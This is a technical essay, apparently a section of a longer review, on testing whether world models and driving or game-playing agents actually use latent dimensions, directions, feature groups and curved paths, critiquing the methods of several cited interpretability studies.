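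The tester can separate the two routes by replaying a recorded drive with its frames and actions fixed. One run adds δ to z_7 only where it enters the controller, another only where it enters the memory network, and a third in both places. Because u is a weighted sum, the changes in u from the first two runs add up exactly to the change from the third. This no longer holds if the memory network receives the controller's new actions instead of the recorded ones, because the new actions have passed through tanh.

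The memory route matters in the racing game, where access to h raised the controller's average score from 632 to 906. But the memory network doesn't need training for h to be useful. *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* cites a separate reproduction that left the network's weights random and still scored 870 ± 120. A random recurrent network mixes recent codes and actions, so its state can contain information about the bend even without training to predict bends.

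The same paper measured the memory activity of its own evolved agent around the track. At each step, it averaged the 256 memory values and calculated how far the average was from its usual level. The deviations were larger near corners, which the paper interprets as a sign that the agent relies on memory most there. However, the controller uses a weighted sum of the values, not their plain average. A single value with a large weight could change the steering while barely changing the average, and changes that shift the average a lot could cancel out in the weighted sum. Plotting the weighted sum, Σ v_mh_m, around the track would show the memory's contribution to steering directly.

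A removal test provides stronger evidence. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studied agents that took about 250 steps to converge when they started an episode without useful memories. Giving them the memory state from an episode that had already converged cut this to about 50 steps. The experimenters then kept only the directions in memory that a correlation analysis had ranked highest and randomised the rest. Convergence still took about 50 steps, so those directions were enough to preserve the speedup, which disappeared in the negative control.

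### An automatic test of pictures and steering

Bairouk and colleagues wanted to test all 32 dimensions of their driving model without inspecting hundreds of pictures by eye. Their controller is a neural circuit policy, a sparsely connected recurrent network with only 19 neurons. Their automatic latent perturbation tool examines the decoder in five steps:

1. Encode an image, move z_j up and down by two posterior spreads, and decode both codes.
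2. Subtract the lower picture from the upper one, and divide the result by its largest value.
3. Mark the pixels above the 90th percentile.
4. Group neighbouring marked pixels into regions, and give each region the object class that is most common in it. The classes come from DeepLabV3+, a network that labels every pixel of an image.
5. Count the regions in each class.

The cut-off in the third step marks about a tenth of the pixels, or about 1,560 in a picture of 78 by 200, however weak the dimension is. A dimension that changes brightness by at most 0.0001 gets as many marks as one that moves the whole road. If the picture doesn't change at all, the second step divides zero by zero. Bairouk and colleagues designed the tool partly to detect uninformative dimensions, but this cut-off can't do so. Using the same minimum change in brightness for every dimension would work better.

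The cut-off also favours pixels that get brighter, so when a dark road shifts sideways, the tool can mark the edge that lightens and miss the one that darkens. Taking absolute values before applying the cut-off would include both edges.

The algorithm also differs from the description in that it counts regions. According to the description, the tool reports the classes that contain most of the marked pixels. If one edge of the road accounts for 900 marked pixels and 12 specks among the trees account for 55 each, the road has more marked pixels, but the algorithm reports the trees because they have more regions.

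Even an accurate label needs a baseline, because if the road covers 40% of the image, about 40% of randomly scattered marks will fall on it. "Road" is also an object class rather than a scene property, so a dimension with this label could change the road's curvature, width, position or colour.

To connect the dimensions with driving, Bairouk and colleagues passed the same altered codes to the controller. Let p be the change in predicted steering after the upward step and m the change after the downward step. Their impact score is

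I = (|p| + |m| + |p − m|) / 3

For a linear response, p = s and m = −s, so the score is (s + s + 2s)/3 = 4s/3. The score is 2s/3 if the wheel turns the same way by the same amount after both steps (p = m = s), or if the dimension affects steering only when it rises (p = s, m = 0). In general, the score is two thirds of |p| + |m| when the two changes have opposite signs, and two thirds of the larger of |p| and |m| when they have the same sign. It therefore mixes the size of a response with its shape and discards its direction. Reporting p and m separately avoids both problems.

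The step size causes a more serious distortion. If steering changes by w for each unit of z_j, a step of two posterior spreads gives s = 2wσ_j, and the score is 8wσ_j/3. Compare two dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight w | Posterior spread | Impact score | Steering change for one dataset spread of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, dataset spread 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Inactive, dataset spread 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.0005 |

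The scores are equal, although differences between images move the steering 2,000 times as far through the first dimension as through the second.

Bairouk and colleagues compared the images on which their model steered worst with those on which it steered best. In the worst tenth, impact scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5, and dimension 2 varied the most. In the best tenth, scores stayed between 0 and 0.5. Bairouk and colleagues suggest that dimension 2 may reflect critical features such as unexpected obstacles. Another possible explanation is that the encoder assigns larger posterior spreads to unfamiliar images, which would lengthen the steps and raise the scores even if the controller's sensitivity stayed the same. Repeating the test with fixed steps would check this. The controller might also respond more strongly in sharp bends, where steering errors tend to be larger. Comparing images of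 roads with similar curvature would test that possibility.

The evaluation used recorded footage, so the car never went where the altered steering would have taken it. The evaluation also did not include removing a dimension or editing a scene.

### Perturbing a predictor

A predictor can also depend on a dimension. If a tester raises z_7 and the racing agent's memory network then predicts a higher z_7 for the next frame, the network may just be copying the value, since consecutive frames look alike.

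A better test is whether raising z_7 has the predicted consequences of a bend. If the road bends left and the driver keeps the wheel straight, the car should end up further to the right of the road's centre. Suppose z_12 rises when the car is further right. Raising z_7 should then raise the predicted z_12 several steps later if the actions keep the wheel straight, and the rise should disappear if the actions steer through the bend. A predictor that passes this test treats z_7 as a bend and doesn't just carry its value forward.

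In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) intervened on the predictor in IRIS, an agent that plays Atari games. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens from a fixed list of 512, and a transformer predicts the next tokens. Zhang trained linear probes to locate the ball and the paddle in Breakout from the transformer's internal state. Zhang then moved the state a distance α along the direction defined by each probe's weights and used the KL divergence to measure how much the predictions changed.

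For the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle, the correlation between the size of the push and the divergence was 0.97. Zhang concludes that the predictor uses these representations. But almost any direction would give this figure. The divergence is zero when α = 0 and can't be negative, so for small pushes it grows as the square of α. If α is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlation between α and α² is

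√(15/16) = 0.97

A random direction with a small, smooth effect would therefore give as high a correlation as the direction for the ball. The size of the effect is more informative than the correlation if the tester compares it with the effect of random pushes of the same length.

At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle. Because the divergence grows with the square of the push, a 16-fold difference means that the predictions are about four times as sensitive to a unit of push along the paddle's direction as along the ball's. The comparison should also scale each push by how much the state normally varies in that direction. If the state varies four times as much along the ball's direction, pushing it by its dataset spread along either direction would have about the same effect.

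The predictions can also change without the predicted ball moving. IRIS has a decoder, so a tester could turn the predicted tokens into images, locate the ball in them with a fixed rule, and check whether it moved the expected distance in the expected direction.

Zhang also removed information by replacing one token at a time with zeros, an average token or a random one. The three methods ranked the tokens in nearly the same order. The most disruptive replacement, in the area that shows the score and bricks, changed about half of the predicted tokens. A predictor has to reproduce the score and the bricks as well as the ball, so its dependence on a token doesn't show that a controller would need that token to play well.

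The second model in the study, DIAMOND, generates frames by gradually removing noise. A linear probe at its narrowest layer recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.81. Zhang reports interventions only for IRIS, so the DIAMOND results don't show whether the model uses the information it encodes.

### Rolling a changed code forward

Liu and colleagues perturbed single dimensions in their action-conditioned JEPA model on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They first matched z_0 to the joint nearest the base (score about 0.80) and z_3 to the outer joint (about 0.89). They then shifted a dimension's value by a multiple of its spread across the dataset, used the model to predict the next code, and decoded the prediction.

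Changing z_0 moved both segments of the arm, while changing z_3 moved mainly the outer one. Liu and colleagues interpret this as support for a link they found in the learned model, in which z_0 influences z_3 but z_3 does not influence z_0.

The geometry of the arm could produce the same pictures even if the predictor doesn't connect the two joints. When a person turns their shoulder, the forearm moves too, even if the elbow stays at the same angle. A decoder that draws the arm correctly will therefore move both segments when only the inner joint changes. To isolate the predictor's effect, the tester should decode the altered code both before and after the prediction step. If the outer segment has already moved before the prediction, its movement isn't evidence that the predictor connects the joints. Comparing the predicted values of z_3 with and without the change to z_0 would avoid the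 decoder.

The model's design also rules out one of the two directions. It predicts each dimension only from that dimension and lower-numbered ones, so z_3 can't affect z_0 in a single step. The inner joint got the lower number, which is some evidence for the direction because training could have placed the joints in the opposite order. But a random order would give the same result half the time.

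In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) specified in advance what their intervention should do. They trained probes to predict which of 64 grid cells a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later, then added a probe's weights for a chosen cell to that vehicle's representation in an early layer. In most cases, they chose a cell in the self-driving car's path and checked whether the car's plan changed to avoid a collision. In the others, they corrected a wrong prediction and checked whether the plan improved.

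The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a policy that imitates recorded drivers, 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning, and 40 of 64 for a model that predicts several vehicles' paths. Random edits of the same strength would show how many of these changes any disturbance would cause. Jeon and colleagues also used a probe to read the plans from a later layer. The results show that information about the other vehicle affects this layer, but the policy's actual steering and braking could still stay the same.

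### Pictures from a decoder added later

Some encoders have no decoder of their own. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) lists which parts several kinds of world model include. PlaNet has a decoder but no trained controller, TD-MPC2 has a controller but no decoder, and the image model I-JEPA has neither. To get pictures from a model without a decoder, a researcher has to train one on the codes from the already trained model, which never uses that decoder itself.

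The decoder added to the evolved racing agent could draw the track, but *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* notes that this does not explain how the agent uses the code to drive. It then plotted the codes from one drive on a two-dimensional map and coloured them by action. Codes for left turns, right turns and straight driving formed separate groups. These groups would form even if the controller ignored the code and steered entirely by memory, because frames from left bends look alike and the car steers left in them.

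An added decoder can also hide differences that exist in the code. In *JEPAhead*, Petrini, Pincinato and colleagues (2026) used simulated city driving to train a predictor on codes from V-JEPA, a frozen video encoder. They trained a separate decoder to turn predicted codes into frames for evaluation. The predicted code was closer to the correct future than to 590 others in 69.0% of cases, compared with 55.3% for repeating the last observed code.

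The decoded frames showed little of this improvement. Their average pixel error fell from 0.0636 to 0.0612, but a measure of perceptual similarity got slightly worse. When Petrini and colleagues decoded the true future codes, the pixel error was still 0.0443, so much of the error would remain even with a perfect predictor.

Conversely, Petrini and colleagues' decoder may add convincing details that the code doesn't specify, because they trained it partly to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. If sharp bends usually have a barrier in the training images, the decoder may draw a barrier whenever the code indicates a bend. Training a second decoder from a different random seed, on images without this association, can expose such additions. If the new images show the bend without the barrier, the first decoder added the barrier.

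### Use because of the property

To conclude that the controller uses z_7 because of the curve, a tester needs to perturb the dimension, remove its information, and make a matching change in the scene.

The perturbation shows whether the action depends on z_7. In the racing agent, the tester can calculate the immediate effect from w_7 and measure the delayed effect by replaying a drive.

The tester can remove the information in z_7 by replacing it with its dataset average in every frame, in the inputs to both the controller and the memory network, and then letting the agent drive. The original agent scored 906 ± 21 over 100 tracks, so the standard error of its average is 2.1. If the altered agent's scores vary by the same amount, a difference of less than about 6 points between the two averages could be due to chance. For the controller without memory, which scored 632 ± 251, the threshold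 is about 70 points. Running the original and altered agents on the same tracks can make the comparison more sensitive.

Where the errors occur matters as well as the score. If z_7 supplies the road's curvature, removing it should cause mistakes in bends and leave driving on the straights largely unaffected. Worse driving on every part of the track suggests that z_7 carries something else, or that the memory network works poorly with the altered codes.

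If removing z_7 doesn't lower the score, the controller may still use it. Another dimension or the memory may supply enough of the same information to keep the car on the road, so the tester should also remove several suspected sources of that information at once. If the score recovers after the controller is retrained without z_7, the other inputs contain what the controller needs, but the original controller may still have relied on z_7.

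Removing an object from the scene can also have effects that are hard to interpret. Jeon and colleagues randomly deleted other vehicles from 10,000 simulated scenes. The policies then left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving should be easier with no other traffic. The policies clearly used information about the other vehicles for more than avoiding them. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to training data in which other vehicles were nearly always present. The drop was smaller for policies trained on more scenes.

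The matching scene change connects the steering to the property. The tester encodes a straight road and a bend that differ in nothing else, and records the difference Δz_k in each dimension. With the memory state fixed, z_7's share of the change in steering is

w_7Δz_7 / Σ_k w_kΔz_k

Challagundla and colleagues include a general version of this calculation in their software. It replaces one internal value in an altered run with its value from the original run, and measures how much of the original output returns. Their formula limits the result to between 0 and 1, which hides any dimension whose effect on the wheel opposes the total change. If z_7 contributes 1.2 to a total change of 1 and z_12 contributes −0.2, their shares are limited to 1 and 0, so z_12 seems irrelevant.

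The table shows the calculation for the invented scene changes from the encoder test. The weights are 0.5 for z_7 and 0.3 for z_12 per dataset spread. Positive numbers steer left, and the other dimensions do not change.

| Change to the scene | Steering from z_7 | Steering from z_12 | Total | Share from z_7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature rises from 0 to 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 96% |
| Car turns 10 degrees to the right | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 85% |
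| Car moves 3 pixels to the right | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 23% |
| Grass becomes 10% darker | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The controller steers into the bend almost entirely through z_7, but z_7 also provides most of the correction when the car points the wrong way on a straight road. In this example, z_7 tracks the position of the far end of the road, which is to the left in both cases. The controller therefore uses z_7 to steer by that position, and it responds to a bend only when the bend moves the far end. With a linear controller, the scene test already shows this, because the contribution w_7z_7 varies with exactly the same scene properties as z_7. A nonlinear controller might use z_7 for one purpose at low speed and another at high speed, so the tester has to measure its steering in each situation.

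*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* combines two of the three tests. The experimenters raised features directly. They also used an image-editing model to change details such as a traffic light or a stop sign, while keeping the car's past motion and route instruction the same, and recorded which features responded. If a feature responds to an added stop sign, and raising that feature makes the planner brake, both results support the same interpretation.

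The study also shows why the other inputs must stay fixed. The experimenters ran 9,000 images with different combinations of route instruction and past motion. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining 67% did not involve the image. A feature that is active in left turns may therefore reflect the instruction to turn left. The racing agent's memory is ambiguous in the same way, because it receives past actions as well as codes. A memory value might be high in left bends only because the car has been steering left. To tell whether the value depends on the bend or the steering, the tester can replay the same actions with different frames, then the same frames with different actions.

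When the car drives freely, its own corrections can hide a dimension's influence. Suppose a tester adds 0.2 to z_7 in every frame on a straight road, using the controller in the table without memory. The wheel first turns left by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. As the car moves left, z_7 and z_12 both fall, which reduces the steering by 0.43/3 = 0.14 per pixel. The car settles about 0.7 pixels to the left of its usual position, with the wheel straight again. Average steering over a long drive would show almost no effect, so the tester should record the car's position too.

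## Testing directions and groups when no single dimension matches

The racing code has only 32 numbers, but many newer encoders output hundreds or thousands. Often a probe can predict the curve of the road from the whole code, but no single dimension passes the tests. The tester can look for the curve in a direction, in a group of dimensions, in a list of features that a second network extracts from the code, or along a bent path through the code. Each option depends on different assumptions about how the encoder arranges its codes.

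### Moving the code along a direction

A direction v has one weight for each latent dimension. Moving a code along it gives

z(α) = z + αv

A single dimension is the special case in which v has one nonzero weight. The tester scales v so that α = 1 moves a code by one dataset spread along that line. The remaining steps are the same as for a single dimension: decode the moved codes, apply the curvature rule and compare the response with those for random directions. The use test also applies to directions. If the racing controller gives z_j the steering weight w_j, moving the code by αv changes the steering sum by exactly α(w_1v_1 + … + w_32v_32).

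One way to find a direction is to fit a linear probe, whose weights p make p·z plus a constant the best prediction of the curvature. Another is to subtract the average codes of two sets of images:

d = (average z for sharp left bends) − (average z for sharp right bends)

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the code, and let m list the covariance of each latent dimension with the curvature. The probe's weights are then

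p = Σ⁻¹m

If the codes and the curvature are jointly normal, d is proportional to m. So the two directions agree when the latent dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and otherwise they generally differ.

The direction that best predicts a property may not be the best one for changing it. In the earlier code, z_7 = curvature and z_12 = offset + 0.5 × curvature. Suppose curvature and offset have a correlation of 0.6 because the car runs wide in bends. The decoder recovers the offset as z_12 − 0.5 × z_7.

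| Direction | Change in (z_7, z_12) | Change in curvature | Change in offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Mean difference | (1, 1.1) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Scenes that differ only in the bend | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |

The probe predicts curvature perfectly from z_7 alone, so it gives z_12 no weight. But a sharper bend at the same offset also raises z_12, so moving only z_7 shifts the road as well. The mean difference has the opposite error, because frames with sharp left bends also tend to have a larger offset. Choosing two sets of images with the same average offset would correct this. The tester can also get the third direction from recorded frames by regressing each latent dimension on curvature and offset together and taking the coefficients for curvature. The regression corrects only for properties the tester has measured.

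Directions for different scene properties can overlap a great deal. *Words in Motion*, by Taş and Wagner, studies motion forecasters, which are networks that predict where a road user will go next. Taş and Wagner took the differences between the networks' internal states for slow and fast movement, and used the first principal component of those differences as the speed direction. They found directions for acceleration and for the change from pedestrian to vehicle in the same way. The speed direction was only 11.5 degrees from the acceleration direction and 10.9 degrees from the pedestrian-to-vehicle direction. Since the cosine of 11 degrees is 0.98, a step towards higher speed goes almost as far towards "vehicle". Taş and Wagner point out that all three changes lead to faster motion. Forecast speed responded almost linearly to the speed direction (R² of 0.969), but a test that records only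 speed can't separate the three properties.

The method also worked much worse on a second dataset. A probe identified the speed class correctly 75% of the time, compared with 95% on the first dataset, and the R² for steering fell to 0.275.

### An edit that worked on the arm but not on the block

*A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, a blog post by orikabeli, documents several failed edits in LeWorldModel, a small JEPA with a 192-number code. The model's task involves a circular arm that pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface. To measure each edit, orikabeli trained small networks to predict the arm's position and the block's position and angle from the code. The blogger then divided the change in the target property by the change in the others, so a ratio of 1 means that the target changed as much as the others.

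Moving along a probe's weights shifted the arm by 60 to 340 pixels and left the scene coherent. Moving along the mean difference reached a ratio of only about 2. LeWorldModel's training pushes codes towards a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. With enough frames, the two directions would coincide if the edited codes had that distribution and the arm's position were a linear function of them. The difference in results suggests that at least one of these conditions failed.

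Another method copied part of the encoder's internal activity from one frame into another. It seemed useless until orikabeli chose source frames where the block had the same angle as in the target frame. The ratio for moving the arm left then reached 5.49.

No method moved the block without moving the arm nearly as far. The post attributes this to the training data, in which the block never moves unless the arm pushes it, and concludes that no edit to the finished model can separate the two. But correlation alone doesn't make separation impossible, as the third row of the table shows. The encoder also sees one frame at a time, so it matters whether the arm and block appear in varied positions relative to each other, not whether they move together. orikabeli proposes a good test, which is to retrain the encoder on frames that position the arm and block independently and then repeat the edits.

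In a deep encoder, the choice of which layer to edit also matters. In LeWorldModel, a probe recovered the block's horizontal position from the first layer with an R² of 0.73, but edits had little selective effect before the tenth of twelve layers. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied image networks that count objects. They found that in the middle layers, the parts of the network's state that correspond to objects strongly influenced the answer, although probes predicted the count poorly from them. In the final layer, probes predicted the count accurately from these parts, but changing them had no effect. A tester who chooses the layer with the best probe score may therefore edit a part of the state that the network no longer uses.

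### Motion spread over dozens of dimensions

In some networks, no single direction holds all the information about a scene property. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of large video encoders. They made videos of a ball rolling in known directions and trained a probe to predict the sine and cosine of the direction of motion. They then removed the probe's directions from the network's internal state, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until the probes did little better than chance. They had to remove roughly 40 to 50 features about a third of the way through the network, where the direction of motion first becomes easy to predict, and up to 80 near the output.

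This count can overstate how many directions an edit needs. In the two-number road code, the first probe uses z_7. After the tester removes z_7, a second probe can predict curvature from z_12 with an R² of 0.65, because z_12 contains half the curvature plus an offset that correlates with the curvature. The procedure therefore counts two directions, although moving along the single direction (1, 0.5) changes the curvature cleanly. With the same procedure, orikabeli found about 21 directions for the arm's position in LeWorldModel, yet moving along one was enough to shift the arm.

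Joseph and colleagues therefore tested edits as well. They used 240 videos to train the probes and 103 others to test the edits, with a separate probe, trained only on the second set, to judge the result. Each edit aimed to change the ball's direction to 90 degrees:

1. Combine the directions of the first K probes into one subspace.
2. Change the network's state only within that subspace, so that all K probes predict 90 degrees.
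3. Use the separate probe to predict the direction from the edited state.

Before editing, its predictions were 82.9 degrees from the target on average. Edits with one to five probes left an error of more than 50 degrees, while edits with 20 probes reduced it to 11.9 degrees. As the predictions approached the target, they moved away from the ball's true direction, which suggests that the edit replaced the old information rather than only adding a second signal.

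The experiment may have needed so many probes partly because it used few training videos. The network's state has 1,024 numbers at each location. If each of the 240 training videos supplied one averaged state, many different sets of weights would fit them equally well, and the separate probe could have learned weights that barely overlap with the first probe's. The edit was also evaluated with a probe rather than with part of the model. Passing the edited state to V-JEPA 2's own predictor would show whether the model predicts that the ball will move in the new direction.

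A tester with a large driving encoder can use the same procedure and plot the curvature response against the number of directions edited. If editing one direction produces nearly the full response, the other directions add little. If the response keeps growing as more directions are edited, a test of any single direction will understate how much the network encodes about the curve.

### Perturbing a group

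A group test changes several latent dimensions at once. It suits a property that needs more than one number, such as a heading stored as a point on a circle. It doesn't assume that the property lies along a straight line. The tester replaces all the numbers in a group with those from another real frame, decodes the result and measures every property. The table of responses has a row for each group instead of each dimension. A random group of the same size is a suitable control.

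The tester should choose the groups before looking at the results, because 32 dimensions form 496 pairs and 4,960 triples. The tester can perturb codes, decode and re-encode them, and group the dimensions that strongly affect each other. Another option is to build the groups into the model.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDLAM*, chose the second option for a latent action model. This kind of model encodes the change between two consecutive video frames, without labels for the action that caused it. GDLAM, short for group-disentangled latent action model, divides this code into four groups of 32 numbers, with one group meant for slowly changing appearance. Each group has its own gate, a map of weights between 0 and 1 that determines where in the image the group acts. Training penalises overlap between the groups and rewards small gates.

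To test the groups, Yang and colleagues added noise to one group at a time, scaled to the group's usual spread, and predicted the next frame again. The response in group i's region when group j changes is

M_ij = |G_i × (D(a′) − D(a))| / |G_i × D(a)|

Here a is the original code, a′ is the code after group j changes, D gives the predicted next frame as a grid of features, and G_i is the gate of group i. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator. The result was averaged over 500 pairs of clips, with four random seeds. In a second test, a small network was trained to predict each group from the other three.

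| Measurement | GDLAM | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Response in the changed group's own region | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Average response in the other groups' regions | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| R² for predicting one group from the others | 0.14 | 0.47 |

Yang and colleagues describe the leakage into other regions as an order of magnitude lower than in any earlier model, but by their own figures it is five to seven times lower. The comparison also favors GDLAM. The earlier models have no groups or gates, so the experimenters split each code in half and assigned the halves to different parts of the image. GDLAM's predictor multiplies each group's direct contribution by its gate, which already confines much of the effect to the group's region.

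Adding noise could have given a group unrealistic values, so they repeated the test by swapping groups between real clips. Every entry in the matrix stayed within 0.03 of its earlier value. The result therefore doesn't depend on unrealistic values within a group, although the swapped groups could still form unrealistic combinations.

The matrix shows that the groups act on different parts of the image, not that they stand for different properties. A group that bends the road and shifts it sideways would score perfectly if no other group affected the road. Two groups that separately controlled the bend and the offset would seem to overlap, as with the pixel heatmaps. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups have no assigned meanings and may not match concepts that people recognise. For a driving model, replacing the gated regions with measured properties would let the matrix show whether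 the groups stand for different properties.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder, the tool behind the 340 path-planner features described earlier, searches for directions without labels. It rewrites an internal state x as a list s, usually much longer and mostly zero:

s = the k largest elements of ReLU(W_enc x), with the rest set to zero

x̂ = W_dec s

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the reconstructed state. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂, often with a penalty on the size of s. A long list is meant to give each property its own element, instead of mixing several properties in each one.

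Raising element i by δ adds δd_i to the reconstructed state, where d_i is column i of W_dec. The edit therefore moves the state along the direction d_i, and the tester can measure its effects in the same way. The encoder adds a rule for when the feature is present in an input.

In 2025, Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues applied this in *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* to a small version of Wayformer, which predicts a vehicle's path from traffic, maps and past movement. They expanded its summary of the scene fourfold, to 49,152 elements, and allowed at most 128 to be active at once. After training, only 26,999 of the elements were active for any scene.

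The scenes that activated element 6958 most strongly all showed left turns. When Motzkus and colleagues raised this element in other scenes, the predicted paths shifted to the left. It also changed the predictions more than the other elements they tested. Other features were harder to name. One might stand for dense traffic, and another seemed to respond to a single recorded scene.

Replacing the original state with its unedited reconstruction moved Wayformer's prediction by 26 centimetres on average, about a fifth of its usual error of 135 centimetres. The 26-centimetre figure is a lower limit, because Wayformer predicts several paths and the calculation uses whichever is closest to the original. Motzkus and colleagues compared the edited predictions with the original ones rather than with those from the unedited reconstruction, so the reconstruction error contributes to every effect they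 measured. A tester can avoid this error by adding δd_i to the original state.

Naming a feature from the image areas where it is active can be misleading, because deep networks move information between locations. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tested this on the image encoder CLIP by adding pieces of an image back and measuring how much of a feature's activity returned. Pieces chosen by tracing the feature back to the input restored far more activity than the pieces where the feature was most active.

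Taş and Wagner used sparse autoencoders only to refine their speed direction, so the forecaster never received a reconstructed state. The refinement raised the R² between step size and the change in forecast speed from 0.969 to 0.984. The best autoencoder had 128 elements, the same number as the forecaster's internal state, so the gain didn't come from having more elements. With 16 elements, the reconstruction loss was nearly nine times as high and the R² fell to 0.770.

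They then used the refined direction to correct a forecaster that predicted movements too fast for its test data. To create this mismatch, they slowed the recorded future movements by about half, which raised the forecasting error. They then moved the forecaster's internal states along the direction towards lower speed. This reduced the average distance error from 3.27 to 1.17 without retraining, which is direct evidence that the forecasts depend on this direction.

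In LeWorldModel, sparse autoencoder features didn't isolate the block's vertical position. orikabeli trained an autoencoder with 768 features and picked the five that best predicted this position. Only two of them followed it more closely than any other property, and removing the selected features changed other properties more than the block's vertical position. Larger autoencoders, combinations of features and edits at other layers didn't help. Some of these autoencoders reconstructed the state with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that individual features can control a property.

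A property may also follow a curve through the code. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders often cover such a curve with many features, each active over a short stretch. A driving encoder might have separate features for slight, moderate and sharp left bends. Raising the "slight left" feature wouldn't produce a sharp bend, and a tester who examined only that feature could miss the property as a whole.

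### Following a curve through the code

A straight edit can fail even between two real codes. The earlier code stores a car's heading as a point on a circle of radius 1, and only the point's direction from the centre affects the picture. Suppose a tester moves in a straight line from the code for 0 degrees to the code for 170 degrees. The drawn car turns by only 5 degrees in the first quarter of the path, then by 160 degrees over the next half. At the midpoint, the code is 0.09 from the centre, far from every real code. Changing the angle in equal steps instead keeps the code on the circle and turns the car evenly.

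Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this idea on mountain car, a simple game in which a car must build up speed to leave a valley. Many of the experimenters work at the interpretability company Goodfire. Their encoder compresses a frame of 128 by 128 pixels into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network uses this code and the action to predict the next frame. They built a path through the codes in four steps:

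1. Encode frames from 100 drives and record the car's true position in each.
2. Divide the positions into 100 bins and average the codes in each occupied bin.
3. Fit a smooth curve s(u) through the averages, where u runs along the curve with the car's position.
4. Move along the curve from the starting position u_0 to the final position u_1.

The straight and curved paths between codes z_0 and z_1 are

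straight: z(t) = (1 − t)z_0 + tz_1

curved: z(t) = s((1 − t)u_0 + tu_1)

with t going from 0 to 1 in both. Wurgaft and colleagues compared 20 points on each path, between a position near the valley's lowest point and one near the goal. On the curved path, the car in the decoded frames moved smoothly up the hill. On the straight path it became blurred or had no clear position, then jumped to the end point.

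The codes for the car's positions lie along a curve that nearly closes on itself, so the codes for the left wall are close to those for the goal. Across 1,225 pairs of positions, the straight-line distance between codes had a correlation of only 0.06 with the distance along a second curve, which represents the model's output. A linear probe still predicted the car's position from the code with an R² of about 0.95, so a tester who relied on that score would have wrongly expected a straight edit to work.

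The distance along the code's own curve had a correlation of 0.996 with that second curve. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the output by converting the distances between a code and points on the first curve into probabilities for the car's position, rather than from decoded frames. The second curve is therefore a function of the first, so some of the agreement results from the method, and the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The decoded frames are better evidence, and a rule for locating the car in each frame would make that evidence quantitative.

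An interactive demo in Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* adds a third path, along the weights of a probe for position, and lets readers compare how far each path moves from real codes. However, the demo's frames are blends of the 20 nearest real states, not pictures from the decoder. A blurred frame means that no single real code is close, but it doesn't show what the decoder would produce.

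Curved movement depends on labels to put the codes in order, and it can bring in correlated properties just as a mean difference can. The mountain-car code also contains velocity, which a probe predicted with an R² of 0.90. Each point on the curve is an average over the velocities in its bin, so if the car tends to go faster in some places than in others, moving along the curve changes its velocity too. Replacing the whole code with a point on the curve also discards whatever else was particular to the base image. To keep that information, a tester can add only the difference between two points on the curve:

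z′ = z + s(u_1) − s(u_0)

The result may then lie slightly off the real codes, so it needs the same checks as any other perturbed code.

For two properties, the tester can fit a surface instead of a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues did this with a language model that had learned a 5 by 5 grid of words from its prompt. Moving along one coordinate of the surface mainly changed the predicted row, and moving along the other mainly changed the predicted column. A similar surface for a driving encoder could have curvature as one coordinate and offset as the other, if the data include enough combinations of the two.

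Fitting a curve is worthwhile only if the codes curve noticeably over the range of the edit. In simulated data with adjustable curvature, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the advantage of a curved method over a straight one grew with the curvature. Before fitting a curve, a tester can average the codes separately for scenes with gentle, moderate and sharp bends. If the average for moderate bends lies close to the line between the other two, a straight direction is probably adequate over that range.
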